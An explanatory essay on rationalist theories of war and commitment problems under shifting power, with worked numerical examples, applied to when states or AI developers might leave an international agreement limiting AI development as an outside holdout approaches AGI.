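# Commitment problems and early exit from agreements when a rival's power is rising fast

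## What is a commitment problem, and why does it make agreements fail?

A commitment problem arises when a deal that would leave every side better off fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. Political scientists use the idea mainly to explain war. A state that expects a rival to become much stronger may attack now, even though both would do better under some peaceful settlement, because the rival cannot credibly promise to keep honouring the settlement once it is strong.

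The same reasoning applies to agreements that limit a technology. States or companies that accept limits on what they build have to consider what happens if an outsider keeps building. There are now detailed proposals for such agreements on artificial intelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt to dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development can proceed without catastrophic risks. A party to such an agreement might see an outsider getting close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most or all economically and militarily relevant cognitive work. Its position would resemble that of a state watching a neighbour rearm, and it might leave the agreement early, while leaving still helps. The theory most relevant to that choice comes from the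 study of war.

### Why war is a puzzle

War destroys things that both sides value, and both sides know before the fighting starts that they will lose something. The central puzzle in Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) is what stops them from agreeing on a settlement in advance and avoiding those losses.

A small example makes the puzzle exact. It follows the set-up in Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, B wins all of it with probability 1 − p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize whoever wins. War is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Let p be 0.7 and d be 0.2:

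- War is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to A.
- War is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to B.

These are the two sides' lock-in payoffs, the least that each can guarantee itself by acting alone now. They add up to 0.80. The bargaining surplus is what is left to share after each side has received its lock-in payoff. Here it is 0.20, the amount the war would have destroyed. A gains from any peaceful share above 0.56. B gains if it gets more than 0.24, which means A gets less than 0.76. So both sides do better than war under any division that gives A between 0.56 and 0.76.

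Peace can hold even if one side would rather fight than accept the present division. Suppose A holds only 0.5 today and would rather fight than keep that. B would much rather hand over another 0.1 than fight for an expected 0.24, so the border moves and the two sides avoid war. Slantchev (2014) shows step by step, in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, that the two sides can never both prefer war to the present division. Even a side that is certain to lose has some leverage. If p were 1, A would expect 0.8 from war, and could still gain from a deal that left B with a little under 0.2.

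The result needs three assumptions, none of which Fearon thinks is especially strong. The sides recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. They do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and they can divide the prize. If these assumptions hold, several familiar explanations of war are incomplete. The lack of a world government to prevent war does not explain why anyone would choose war over a less costly deal. Nor is it enough that each side expects to gain more from war than it costs, since A in the example expects this and there are still deals that both sides would prefer to war.

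### Two ways for the deal to fail

Fearon finds two mechanisms that can keep rational states from a deal inside the range. In the first, each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and gains from exaggerating or hiding it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate by talking, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and a convincing account of the Japanese war plan would have helped Russia defeat Japan.

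The other mechanism is the commitment problem, which can operate even when both sides know everything relevant about each other.

Fearon also considers stakes that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but gives them less weight because most disputes have many dimensions. States can pay each other, trade one issue against another, take turns or draw lots. Fearon notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. When leaders do none of this, the obstacle usually lies in domestic politics rather than in the object itself. Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose A and B cannot split their prize. They could still hold a draw that gives A a 70% chance of winning it and B a 30% chance. The draw is worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, while war is worth 0.56 and 0.24. Both prefer the draw, but neither can commit to accepting a loss,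 because the loser can still start a war.

Powell also takes commitment problems seriously because private information explains some conflicts badly. In long civil wars, the fighters know each other's strength and tactics well within a few years, yet they keep fighting. In 1939, Britain moved towards war as it became surer of what Hitler wanted, because it was unwilling to satisfy him. If uncertainty had been the only obstacle, learning more should have brought a settlement closer.

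### When the missing enforcer matters

Fearon argues that the lack of a court or police force above states undermines agreements only where one side will later have a reason to renege. This is narrower than the claim, often made, that agreements between states fail because nobody can enforce them. Suppose A and B settle on 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. As long as A's chance of winning a war stays at 0.7, neither side can gain by fighting, this year or in ten years, so the settlement needs no enforcer.

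Now suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning will rise to 0.9 next year and stay there. War will then be worth 0.72 to A and 0.08 to B, so A's acceptable shares will run from 0.72 to 0.92. A's old share of 0.65 falls below that range. A will ask for more, and B will agree because war would leave it with only 0.08. A can promise today not to ask for more, and may mean it, but nothing holds A to the promise. B therefore has to compare fighting now with accepting one good year followed by many worse ones. If the shift in power is large enough relative to the cost of war, B fights.

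In Fearon's account, B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. B also has a commitment problem. If B could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, A could not exploit its new strength and B would have no reason to fight now. But A knows that when next year comes, giving way will be the better choice for B.

This is one of three commitment problems that Fearon describes. The second arises when striking first brings a large advantage, and the third when the thing in dispute is a source of power, so that the side that concedes it will be weaker in later disputes. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to the Soviet Union, in large part because the Finns believed that Stalin would use the gain to press for more, and war followed. Powell shows that all three problems have the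 same root: power shifts so far and so quickly that the side gaining it cannot credibly compensate the other.

A commitment problem can exist without any mistrust of the other side's motives. In the example, B may know for certain that A is not greedy, dislikes war and wishes B no harm, and still expect A to use a stronger bargaining position once it has one. Reassurance about A's intentions therefore does not solve the problem. Fearon does not deny that real leaders also worry about motives, and such worries can make a commitment problem worse, but they are a separate cause.

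Cheating is different again. A cheat breaks the terms in secret today, and the natural remedy is inspection. A, in the example, hides nothing. Its growth may be perfectly visible and perfectly legal, and it asks for new terms in the open. Perfect monitoring would give B an accurate forecast of its own decline and no protection from it. (Cheating can of course be how a power shift comes about, and then the two problems arrive together.)

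Some commitment problems are prisoner's dilemmas, but those caused by shifting power work differently. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting now, whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. When power is shifting, A would rather wait than defect on the day of signing, and B would also keep the deal if somebody could freeze A's strength. The deal fails because B compares this year with later ones, when A will be stronger. In a prisoner's dilemma, the usual solution is for players who expect to meet again to punish each other for defecting. This works less well here because B would have to punish A, and by then B will be too weak for that to be worthwhile.

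### Preventive and preemptive action

Preventive action means acting now against a rival expected to be stronger later, while preemptive action means acting first because an attack or defection by the other side seems imminent. Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, distinguishes the two and traces the preventive motive to leaders' perception that their state's power is declining relative to a rising adversary, and their fear of the consequences. A preventive attacker acts on a forecast, possibly years ahead, about a rival that may have no plan to attack anyone. *Preventive War*, a short teaching page from Game Theory 101, describes the declining state's choice as one between a costly but advantageous war today and an efficient but disadvantageous peace tomorrow.

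Fearon illustrates preemption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce a deal, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings do not help, because the one who gets shot cannot retaliate.

The earlier numbers can show how this works between states. Let A's chance of winning be 0.85 if A strikes first and 0.55 if B does. Attacking first is now worth 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 to A and 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 to B. These sum to 1.04, more than the whole prize, so under any division at least one side would gain by attacking first. Both would still prefer some divisions to war, but neither could trust the other to keep to one. Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars. He finds no evidence that European leaders reasoned this way even in July 1914, when they held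 extreme views about the value of striking first. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other causes of war more dangerous by narrowing the range of stable deals, and that preventive motives have mattered more in practice.

Powell's argument narrows the difference between preemptive and preventive action. A state that decides not to strike first gives its opponent the chance to do so, which is itself a shift in power that happens in a single move. The two kinds of action still rest on different beliefs and need different evidence. Signs that a rival is about to strike can justify preemption, while the case for preventive action depends on a prediction about how strong the rival will be and what it will then demand.

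Writers on AI often say "preemptive" where scholars of war would say "preventive". *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises the idea that great powers could deter each other from racing by threatening strikes on AI facilities. It uses "preemptive attack" for a strike meant to stop a rival before it reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks). Scholars of war would call that strike preventive, because the rival need not be about to attack. Likewise, "preemptive defection" from an AI agreement usually means leaving before an outsider gains an expected advantage, which is also preventive. Defection would be preemptive if a member left because it believed another member was about to leave.

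### The restrained party, its partner and the holdout

In the models above, a declining side bargains with a rising one. A model of an AI agreement needs at least three actors. A restrained party is a state or developer that has accepted limits on what it builds or on what it hands over to AI. Its partner is another member under the same limits. A holdout is an actor that could develop the restricted technology and has not accepted the limits.

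A party restrained by an agreement can find its position getting worse each month even if its partner keeps every term, because a holdout that never joined can keep building without breaking a promise. Good behaviour inside the agreement will not change that. All three may well prefer a different bargain, such as one in which the holdout goes on building but leaves the other two a fair share of influence afterwards. However, the holdout cannot bind itself to share that influence later. The partner can see the same forecast and cannot bind itself to stay in the agreement. The restrained party may therefore have a preventive reason to leave, because the holdout is gaining power, and a preemptive one, because its partner may leave first.

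Leaving the agreement plays the same role as war in the two-sided model. The party gives up whatever the restraint was protecting and secures what it can get on its own. The parallel is imperfect because a state that wins a preventive war may stop its rival's rise, whereas a party that leaves an agreement only frees itself to grow as well. Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that the theory of war itself does not explain how fighting solves a commitment problem unless one side is completely destroyed, which very rarely happens. This objection is harder to answer for exit than for war, because exit does not even weaken the holdout. Leaving can make sense only if the party that leaves can still catch up, or at least fall behind more slowly.

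The restrained party has five options:

- It can stay, keep to the limits and accept whatever terms the holdout is later able to impose. At the extreme the holdout gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other actor or coalition could constrain it.
- It can renegotiate, either with its partner for looser limits or with the holdout for its entry into the agreement. The holdout might have reason to listen, since Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away part of its new strength if that spares it an attack.
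- It can leave openly and resume the restricted work. The partner learns of this at once and may follow.
- It can defect covertly, resuming the work in secret while remaining a member. This may keep the partner restrained for as long as the secret lasts.
- It can act against the holdout, using economic pressure, sabotage or force to slow the holdout's progress. Of the five, this is the closest to preventive war, and it risks a conflict with an actor that has violated nothing.

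Open departure and covert defection both count as early exit if they happen before the holdout's expected advantage has arrived.

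## How large must a power shift be before waiting costs more than fighting?

A declining state does not go to war over every loss of power. A small loss harms it less than fighting would, and if its rival gains strength slowly, the two sides have time to adjust the terms between them. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) argues that no peaceful arrangement can hold if the shift in power in one period is larger than the bargaining surplus.

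### What each side can lock in

In Powell's model, two states divide a new prize in every period, rather than the single prize of the earlier examples. Two countries might share the yearly revenue from a disputed province in this way. Each prize is worth 1. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the states value the next period relative to this one. If δ is 0.99, a prize next period is worth 0.99 today, and the total value of the endless stream of prizes, written V, is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

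State A is rising and state B is declining. If they fight this period, A wins with probability 0.3. From next period on, A would win with probability 0.6, and both states know it. The winner takes the whole stream, less the fraction d that fighting destroys, which is 0.2 here. Write M for a side's lock-in payoff:

- A can lock in 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24 by fighting now.
- B can lock in 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56 by fighting now.
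- A will be able to lock in 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 = 48 next period, and B only 32.

Today's lock-in payoffs add up to 80 out of a total of 100, so the bargaining surplus is 20.

### What the rising side can credibly offer

B will keep the peace only if A can offer it at least 56. A can hand over this period's entire prize, which is worth 1, but the rest must come from promises about later periods. Next period A will be able to get 48 by fighting, so B won't believe a promise that leaves A with less. B can therefore count on at most 100 − 48 = 52 from next period on, which is worth 0.99 × 52 = 51.48 today. A's best credible offer is 1 + 51.48 = 52.48, which is 3.52 less than B requires, so B fights.

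A would pay the full 56 if it could bind itself to do so, because it would keep 44, compared with 24 from a war. There is enough money to make the payment, but most of it arrives after A has become strong enough to keep it.

In symbols, B fights if

M_B(t) > 1 + δ[V − M_A(t+1)]

Here t is the current period. This period's prize plus the discounted value of all later ones is just the whole stream, so 1 + δV = V. The condition becomes

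M_B(t) + δM_A(t+1) > V

What B can take now and what A can take next period add up to more than there is. In the example they come to 56 + 47.52 = 103.52, out of a total of 100. Subtracting M_A(t) from both sides and rearranging gives the form that Powell uses in his later article:

δM_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)]

The left side is the one-period power shift, measured by how much more A can lock in, and the right side is the bargaining surplus. In the example, the shift is 47.52 − 24 = 23.52 and the surplus is 20.

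The derivation relies only on the fact that neither side will accept less than it can guarantee itself. It does not depend on who makes the offers or in what order, so changing the negotiating procedure cannot preserve peace once the condition holds.

The condition can never hold if power doesn't shift. If A's chance of winning stayed at 0.3, the left side would be 0.99 × 24 − 24 = −0.24, and the surplus would still be 20. Powell points out that this is why patient players can always sustain an efficient outcome in repeated games, where they face the same situation over and over. Patience helps in those games because players care about being punished later. When power is shifting, patience makes an efficient outcome harder to sustain, because a patient B gives more weight to the bad years ahead.

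The argument also applies outside war. Powell finds the same structure in models of coups, secessionist rebellions and party politics. In the party politics model, by the political scientist Rui de Figueiredo, a party that rarely wins elections happens to hold office. Its opponents will soon be back in power, and it will rarely be able to punish them for scrapping its programmes. It therefore locks in its share by protecting the programmes with rigid administrative procedures, even though the procedures make the programmes work less well. Powell thinks the direct evidence for the mechanism is strongest in this case. De Figueiredo found that fiscal conservatives with a weak hold on their state's legislature were significantly more likely than those with a strong hold to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single items of spending.

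### How the cost of war sets the threshold

In Fearon's model of preventive war, the threshold depends on a single number. A's chance of winning rises once, from p to p + Δ, and then stays there. Powell shows what happens when both sides are very patient, so that δ is close to 1 and one period's prize hardly matters. Measured per period, B gets (1 − p)(1 − d) by fighting now. If it waits, the best it can hope for is whatever remains after A has received its new lock-in payoff, which is 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). Fighting is better when

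Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is what B gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is what the war destroys. The starting balance p no longer appears, so a state that falls from near-certain victory to even odds faces the same calculation as one that falls from even odds to near-certain defeat.

In the example, Δ is 0.3, so the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.2. Dividing both sides by 1 − d shows how large the rise must be for other costs of war.

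| Share of the prize that war destroys | Rise in A's chance of winning that makes war unavoidable |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | more than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | more than 11 points |
| 20% | more than 25 points |
| 30% | more than 43 points |
| 40% | more than 67 points |
| 50% | no rise is large enough |

The threshold rises faster than the share of the stream that war destroys, because a more destructive war also leaves B less to win. If war would destroy half the stream, even a shift from certain victory to certain defeat does not meet the condition. The thresholds are a little higher when the sides are slightly less patient. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a starting chance of 0.3, the 25-point threshold rises to about 25.6 points.

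### Slow shifts can also cause war

If A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.6 in three steps of 0.1, one per period, with the discount factor still at 0.99, its lock-in payoff goes from 24 to 32, then 40, then 48. The one-period shifts are 7.68, 7.60 and 7.52, far below the surplus of 20, so no step meets Powell's condition.

Yet B should still fight. The most generous peace that A can credibly offer gives B the entire prize for three periods, after which A takes the 48 it can then get by force and B keeps 52. Discounted to today, this is worth

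1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ × 52 ≈ 53.4

Fighting at once is worth 56. Spreading the shift out has improved the best possible peace by less than 1.

Powell's condition misses this case because it looks only one period ahead. After the first step A can lock in 32, which seems to leave up to 68 for B. But B cannot expect to collect 68, because A has two more steps to come. The cure is to run the same argument over k periods instead of one. B fights if

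M_B(t) > V − δ^k M_A(t+k)

With the numbers above, this holds when δ^k × 48 is greater than 44, or δ^k is above about 0.917. B therefore fights if waiting until the end of the shift reduces the value of a prize by less than about 8%. At a discount factor of 0.99, war would still follow if A's rise took eight periods. If it took nine, B could do slightly better under the best possible peace than by fighting.

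Krainin (2015) derives a sufficient condition for preventive war. It implies that relatively slow shifts in power can cause war if they persist, and that a shift may cause war only after some delay.

A small change to the example shows how the two sides can delay a war. Suppose A's chance of winning stays at 0.3 for one more period and then jumps to 0.6. B will have to fight before the jump but need not fight today. If it waits one period, it collects a share of today's prize and can still get 56 by fighting next period, which is worth 55.44 now. B gains by waiting if its share today is above 0.56, and A gains if B's share is below 0.76. If the share is between those values, both sides prefer one more period of peace, even though both know war will follow.

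Powell suspected that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause war through his mechanism, although he added that it is very hard to choose realistic numbers for such a simple model. Krainin's result bears on this doubt because modest yearly gains can add up to a decisive one within the time that leaders care about, even if the shift in any one period is too small to cause war by itself. Krainin presents the result as a link between bargaining models and power transition theory, an older body of work that emphasises long-term shifts of power between states.

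### What changes when the states care less about the future

A lower discount factor changes the outcome. At 0.9 the whole stream is worth only 10, and B can lock in 5.6 by fighting at once. The same calculations then give these values to B:

| Discount factor | Fighting at once | Best peace, one jump | Best peace, three steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 56 | 52.5 | 53.4 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 5.68 | 6.50 |

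With the less patient states, neither path forces a war. The single jump comes close, because A can avoid war only by giving B at least 92% of this period's prize and the whole surplus from next period on. Three steps leave much more room for a peaceful deal, because B puts more weight on the three good periods relative to everything after them.

A discount factor means little without the length of the period it covers. A factor of 0.99 per month comes to about 0.89 over a year. The eight periods over which A could spread its rise and still face war would be eight months if each period is a month, or eight years if each is a year. Whether a state should act early therefore depends both on how fast its rival is expected to grow and on how heavily its leaders discount the time that growth will take.

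### First strikes and dangerous concessions

The same condition covers the other two commitment problems that Fearon described, including the advantage of striking first. In the earlier example, A would win with probability 0.85 if it struck first and 0.55 if B did. If B makes an offer instead of attacking, A gets its own opportunity to strike, and its chance of winning rises from 0.55 to 0.85. That is a shift of 0.3, and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 is again more than 0.2. Powell shows more generally that, for patient states, no division is safe when the gap between a state's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if it is struck first, multiplied by 1 − d, exceeds d. This gap replaces Δ in the formula for preventive war.

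Concessions that shift power are more complicated. In a 1996 model, which Powell describes and extends, Fearon found that such concessions do not by themselves lead to war, even though each one strengthens the rival and invites another demand. In the model, A's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it already holds. In each period A demands a new division of the territory, and B either accepts or fights. War costs each side a fixed amount.

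Some invented numbers show why B gives way. Let the discount factor be 0.99 again. A holds 0.3 of the territory, worth 30 if nothing changes, and would win a war with probability 0.6. Fighting costs each side 20, so war is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to A and 40 − 20 = 20 to B. A is dissatisfied and demands more. Suppose each extra hundredth of the territory raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, and it demands 0.305:

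- B keeps 0.695 of the territory this period.
- Next period war will be worth 39.5 − 20 = 19.5 to B, or 19.305 today.
- Together these come to 20, exactly what B would get by fighting now.

B accepts, and next period A makes another small demand. B loses ground a little at a time, but it would never do better by resisting. Peace lasts because each concession changes the balance only slightly.

Now suppose the next strip of land contains a mountain pass, and A's chance of winning jumps from 0.6 to 0.7 as soon as it controls the pass. Even if the strip is tiny, conceding it leaves B with at most 0.7 this period and a war worth 30 − 20 = 10 next period, which together are worth 10.6 today, compared with 20 from fighting now. A will not stop short of the pass, because it prefers a war worth 40 to keeping what it has. So the states fight over land that may be worth almost nothing in itself.

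In Fearon's version, a jump of any size can cause war if the states are patient enough. Powell does not think this result is robust. It arises partly because a fixed cost of war becomes negligible next to an endless stream of prizes. If war instead destroys a fraction d of the stream, and the side making the concessions can make take-it-or-leave-it offers, war requires a jump of at least d/(1 − d). This is 0.25 in the main example, the same as the threshold for preventive war. If the side gaining power makes the offers, any jump may still be enough.

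The figure of 52.48 in the main example assumed that A, once strong, would take only the 48 it could get by fighting and leave the entire surplus to B. If A could dictate terms, B would receive only its lock-in payoff of 32 from next period on, and waiting would be worth at most 1 + 0.99 × 32 = 32.7. The two cases with a discount factor of 0.9 would no longer be safe from war either, because waiting would be worth at most 3.88 with the single jump and 5.32 with three steps, compared with 5.6 for fighting at once. Powell's condition therefore marks the point at which war becomes unavoidable, but bargaining can still fail well below it.

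### What the result assumes

Both sides have to know about the shift, but they need not be certain it will happen. The general version of Powell's condition uses expected lock-in payoffs, so a likely shift can have the same effect as a sure one. Suppose A's chance of winning may jump from 0.3 to 0.6 next period, and otherwise stays at 0.3 for good. With a discount factor of 0.99, the condition holds only if the probability of the jump is above about 85%, so a merely plausible forecast of A's rise would not be enough. The two sides also have to agree on the odds, because otherwise private information becomes a separate cause of conflict. The model takes the shift as given, although a rival can often choose whether to build up its strength.

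The model also predicts that the declining state starts the war, since a rising state will be stronger later and should want peace. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, count this prediction against the models of Fearon and Powell, because Germany and Japan were weak but rising when they went to war in the Second World War. Part of the explanation for Germany may be that its leaders expected its rise to end. According to the record of a November 1937 conference that Powell cites, Hitler expected Germany's relative military strength to peak in 1943–45. A state that is rising today but expects to decline within a few years can also have a preventive motive for war.

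The analysis so far also assumes that each state acts as a single decision-maker. Powell shows that a government may prefer war even when its country would do better under a settlement. In the earlier single-prize example, A wins with probability 0.7, war destroys 0.2 of the prize, and both states prefer any share for A between 0.56 and 0.76 to war. Suppose A's governing faction gets 90% of whatever A holds if it stays in power and 10% if it loses power. Its chance of staying is 50% under peace and 90% after victory. The faction then expects to get half of A's holdings under peace and 82% after victory, so war is worth 0.56 × 0.82 ≈ 0.46 to it. It will accept no peaceful share for A below 0.92, while B will concede at most 0.76. They fight because victory would shift the balance between factions inside A, even though the balance between the two countries has not changed.

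Powell says the condition extends easily to more players, but he states and proves it for two. An agreement with a partner inside and a holdout outside involves at least three players, and what each can secure alone may depend on what the other two do.

Finally, the condition leaves out the cost of keeping the peace. If the states must keep paying to deter each other, war can be rational even without a power shift. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that an indefinite effort to stay ahead of the Soviet Union would cost so much that it would push the United States into war or some form of dictatorship. Powell models this as a choice between arming indefinitely and fighting once to try to eliminate the threat. If two very patient states together spend 25% of their resources on arms, and a war would destroy 20%, at least one of them does better by attacking, because victory would end the need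 for that spending.

### Does fighting actually solve the problem?

In all of these calculations, war is a single event after which the winner keeps the whole stream and the loser is finished. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) objects that most wars don't end this way. Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended without a total military victory, with both sides agreeing to stop while they could still fight. If the commitment problem remained when they stopped, peace was possible despite it, and it is hard to see how it could have caused the war. If the problem was gone, the theory should explain how the fighting removed it.

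One model treats war as a series of battles. Each battle uses up resources on both sides and carries some risk that one side collapses, in which case the other takes everything that is left. The sides can agree on a division before any battle, but either could then launch a surprise attack straight after the agreement. Because its opponent has stopped fighting, the attacker runs no risk of collapsing in that battle. A settlement lasts only if neither side gains from such an attack.

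Fighting makes a settlement possible by destroying what a surprise attack could win. In one example, two sides with resources of 30 each dispute a prize worth 12. Each battle destroys 1 unit of each side's resources and has an 18% chance of ending in a collapse. At the start, the resources and the prize total 72, and no settlement is safe. After twelve battles only 48 remains, which reduces the temptation to attack enough for peace to hold, and the sides settle. If they split the remainder equally, each gets 24, less than the 30 it would have kept by giving up the prize at the outset.

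The chance of later peace also prolongs the war. If the sides could credibly threaten to fight until one of them was exhausted, they could settle from the sixth period. But both know they will make peace in the thirteenth period if they get that far, so neither believes the threat. A surprise attack before then risks only a few more battles, too weak a punishment to deter one.

This shows that fighting can remove a commitment problem without destroying either side. It is less convincing as an account of how most wars end. With an 18% risk of collapse in each battle, both sides survive twelve battles only about 9% of the time, so wars like the one in the example would nearly always end in collapse. Other numbers would give other odds, but the example does not reproduce the pattern that prompted the objection. The power shift in the model also comes from surprise, not from growth. Leventoğlu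 and Slantchev expect their results to carry over to shifts caused by growth because the mechanism is the same. But destroying resources on both sides may only postpone the problem if the rising rival still grows faster after the war.

The case for preventive war is sensitive to whether the war's result lasts. In the single-jump example, B expects to lock in 56 by fighting, while the best offer A could credibly make is worth 52.48 to B. Fighting therefore gains B only 3.52, about 6% of the 56. If A could recover afterwards and begin to rise again, fighting would be worth less than 56 to B, and if it were worth less than 52.48, B would do better to accept A's offer.

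## Why might a party leave an agreement early instead of at the last moment?

Leaving an agreement does not stop the holdout from advancing, so the restrained party gains only the progress it can then make by its own efforts. Suppose the holdout advances by 3 units each period, and the party could advance by 0.5 outside the agreement. For each period it stays in, the party then forgoes 0.5 units of progress, not 3.

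An agreement to limit a technology also removes a defence that declining states normally have. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell argues that a state that suffers an economic shock can offset part of the damage by moving resources from civilian goods to arms, which is a reason to doubt that power often shifts by more than the bargaining surplus. If a member of an agreement to limit AI is losing ground in AI, it cannot respond by building more AI without leaving or cheating.

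Exit also harms the partner left in the agreement, which now faces two actors building without limits instead of one. This gives the partner a stronger reason to leave too, so a party considering exit should assume that the partner's restraint will end along with its own.

### A simple model of when to leave

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Each period inside the agreement is worth 1 to the party, because the restraint protects it from some of the dangers of a race. But in each period the party also loses ground it could have gained outside, and the loss is lasting. The first period's loss is 0.45, counting all its later effects. The party should stay for another period as long as the loss from doing so is less than 1.

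If the cost stays at 0.45, the party gains 0.55 from every period and never leaves, even if the holdout keeps getting further ahead.

The loss could also grow, because research that the party skips this year would have made next year's research faster. The table shows how much the ground lost in each period harms the party.

| Period | Constant cost | Doubles every two periods | Doubles every period |
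| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.27 | 3.60 |

If the cost doubles every two periods, the party stays for three periods and then leaves, with a total net gain of 1.01. If it doubles every period, the party leaves after two, with a net gain of 0.65. In both cases the party prefers to stay at first and leaves later, much as Krainin found that a power shift may cause war only after a delay.

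Making the agreement more valuable delays the exit only slightly. If each period inside were worth 2 instead of 1, the party would stay only until the harm from losing ground had doubled once more, which adds two periods on the slower path and one on the faster path. To keep the party in for good, the agreement's value would have to grow as fast as that harm.

### Notice, rebuilding and the point of no return

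A party that has dismantled its research programme can't compete as soon as it leaves, because it first has to hire people, obtain computer chips and train new systems. Suppose this takes one period, during which the party keeps losing ground but no longer benefits from the agreement. On the slower path, it should then leave after two periods instead of three. It loses the same amount of ground as before but benefits for one fewer period, so its net gain falls from 1.01 to 0.01. If rebuilding took two periods, the party would be better off never joining.

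Many agreements could also require a member to announce its departure in advance and keep to the limits until the notice period ends. If notice and rebuilding each take one period, the party on the slower path has to give notice after the first period. On the faster path, it would have to give notice on the day it joined. A party that foresaw this would stay out, because it would gain 1 from its single period inside and lose ground worth 0.45 + 0.90 = 1.35.

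The faster the harm from staying in the agreement grows, the more a fixed delay matters. Suppose notice and rebuilding together take 12 months. If the harm doubles every two years, the party has to decide when the harm is about 71% of the level that would justify leaving. If it doubles every four months, that figure falls to one-eighth. The party still clearly benefits from the agreement at that point, so the case for leaving depends entirely on a forecast.

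Notice gives the partner time to prepare and both sides time to negotiate. But a party that defects secretly doesn't give notice, so a longer notice period makes defecting secretly more attractive relative to leaving openly, unless inspectors are likely to discover it.

There may also be a point after which the party on the slower path can no longer catch up. If that point comes at the end of the second period, the party will leave then and give up the 0.10 it would have gained by staying for a third. This loss is small, but the party can leave at the right time only if it knows when that point comes.

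A party usually won't know when the last moment to leave is. Suppose that staying past it would cost the party 5. A third period inside is worth only 0.10, so the party should leave before that period if the chance of passing the last moment during it is more than 2%. Even a party whose lost ground costs a constant 0.45 each period should leave if the chance rises above 11%. Uncertainty about the deadline can therefore make a party leave early when steady losses alone would not.

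### When can partners trust each other to stay?

The timing model treats the partner's behavior as fixed, but the partner can also break the agreement. The theory of repeated games gives a condition under which neither party gains by defecting. Let g be the one-period gain from defecting, and let v be how much more each party gets per period from continued cooperation than it would after a breakdown. If one defection ends cooperation for good, the defector gains g once and loses v in every later period.

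The later periods count for less because the party discounts them and because they may never come. Let β be the discount factor multiplied by the chance that the game continues for another period. The defector's future loss is βv + β²v + β³v and so on, which adds up to β/(1 − β) times v. Cooperation can hold if

g ≤ [β/(1 − β)] × v

Let the discount factor be 0.95, the gain from defecting 5 and the value of cooperation 1. If the game is certain to continue, the future is worth 0.95/0.05 = 19, and nobody is tempted. A chance that the game will end changes this quickly:

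- With a 10% chance of ending each period, β is 0.855 and the future is worth about 5.9. The agreement holds.
- With a 15% chance, β is about 0.81 and the future is worth about 4.2. The agreement breaks.

For two partners in an AI agreement, the game might end when the holdout gains so large a lead that their own restraint no longer matters. The agreement can fail before then, once the chance of this happening in any given period passes a threshold a little above 12%. An increase of a few percentage points is enough.

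The agreement can also break before the risk has risen. Suppose the chance of ending is 10% this period, and both partners know it will be 20% in every later period. Next period the future will be worth only 0.76/0.24, or about 3.2, which is too little to keep them cooperating, so both will defect then. That leaves no future cooperation to protect, so both defect today. The agreement would have held if the risk had stayed at 10%.

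Laboratory experiments support the basic idea. In *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, Dal Bó had people play prisoner's dilemmas in which chance decided after each round whether there would be another. They cooperated more when the probability of continuing was higher. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette 2016) pooled data from many such experiments and found that cooperation is more likely where the theory allows it. Because the players were individuals in a laboratory, these results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for any threshold between states.

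### How a known end date can bring the exit forward

If everyone knows which period will be the last, the condition above no longer protects the agreement. Nobody can punish a defection in the last period, so both parties defect in it. Nothing they do in the period before can change that, so they defect in that period too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction and the resulting collapse unraveling. A fixed expiry date could cause unraveling, as could a forecast, shared by both parties, that the holdout will reach AGI in a particular year.

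In the timing model, unraveling can stop partway. Suppose both partners are on the slower path, where each would like to leave after three periods, and leaving one period before the other gives a head start worth 0.5. The third period inside is worth only 0.10 to each partner, so each prefers to leave after two periods and take the head start. But the second period is worth only 0.36, so each would rather leave after one. The first period is worth 0.55, which is more than the head start, so neither leaves before then. Both leave after one period with a net gain of 0.55, when they could have stayed for three and gained 1.01. If the head start were worth 0.6, neither would stay even for the first period.

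This gives notice periods a second use. If the rules free both partners when one partner's notice runs out, neither gains a head start by leaving openly. Both can then plan to stay for the full three periods, provided that neither can rebuild in secret.

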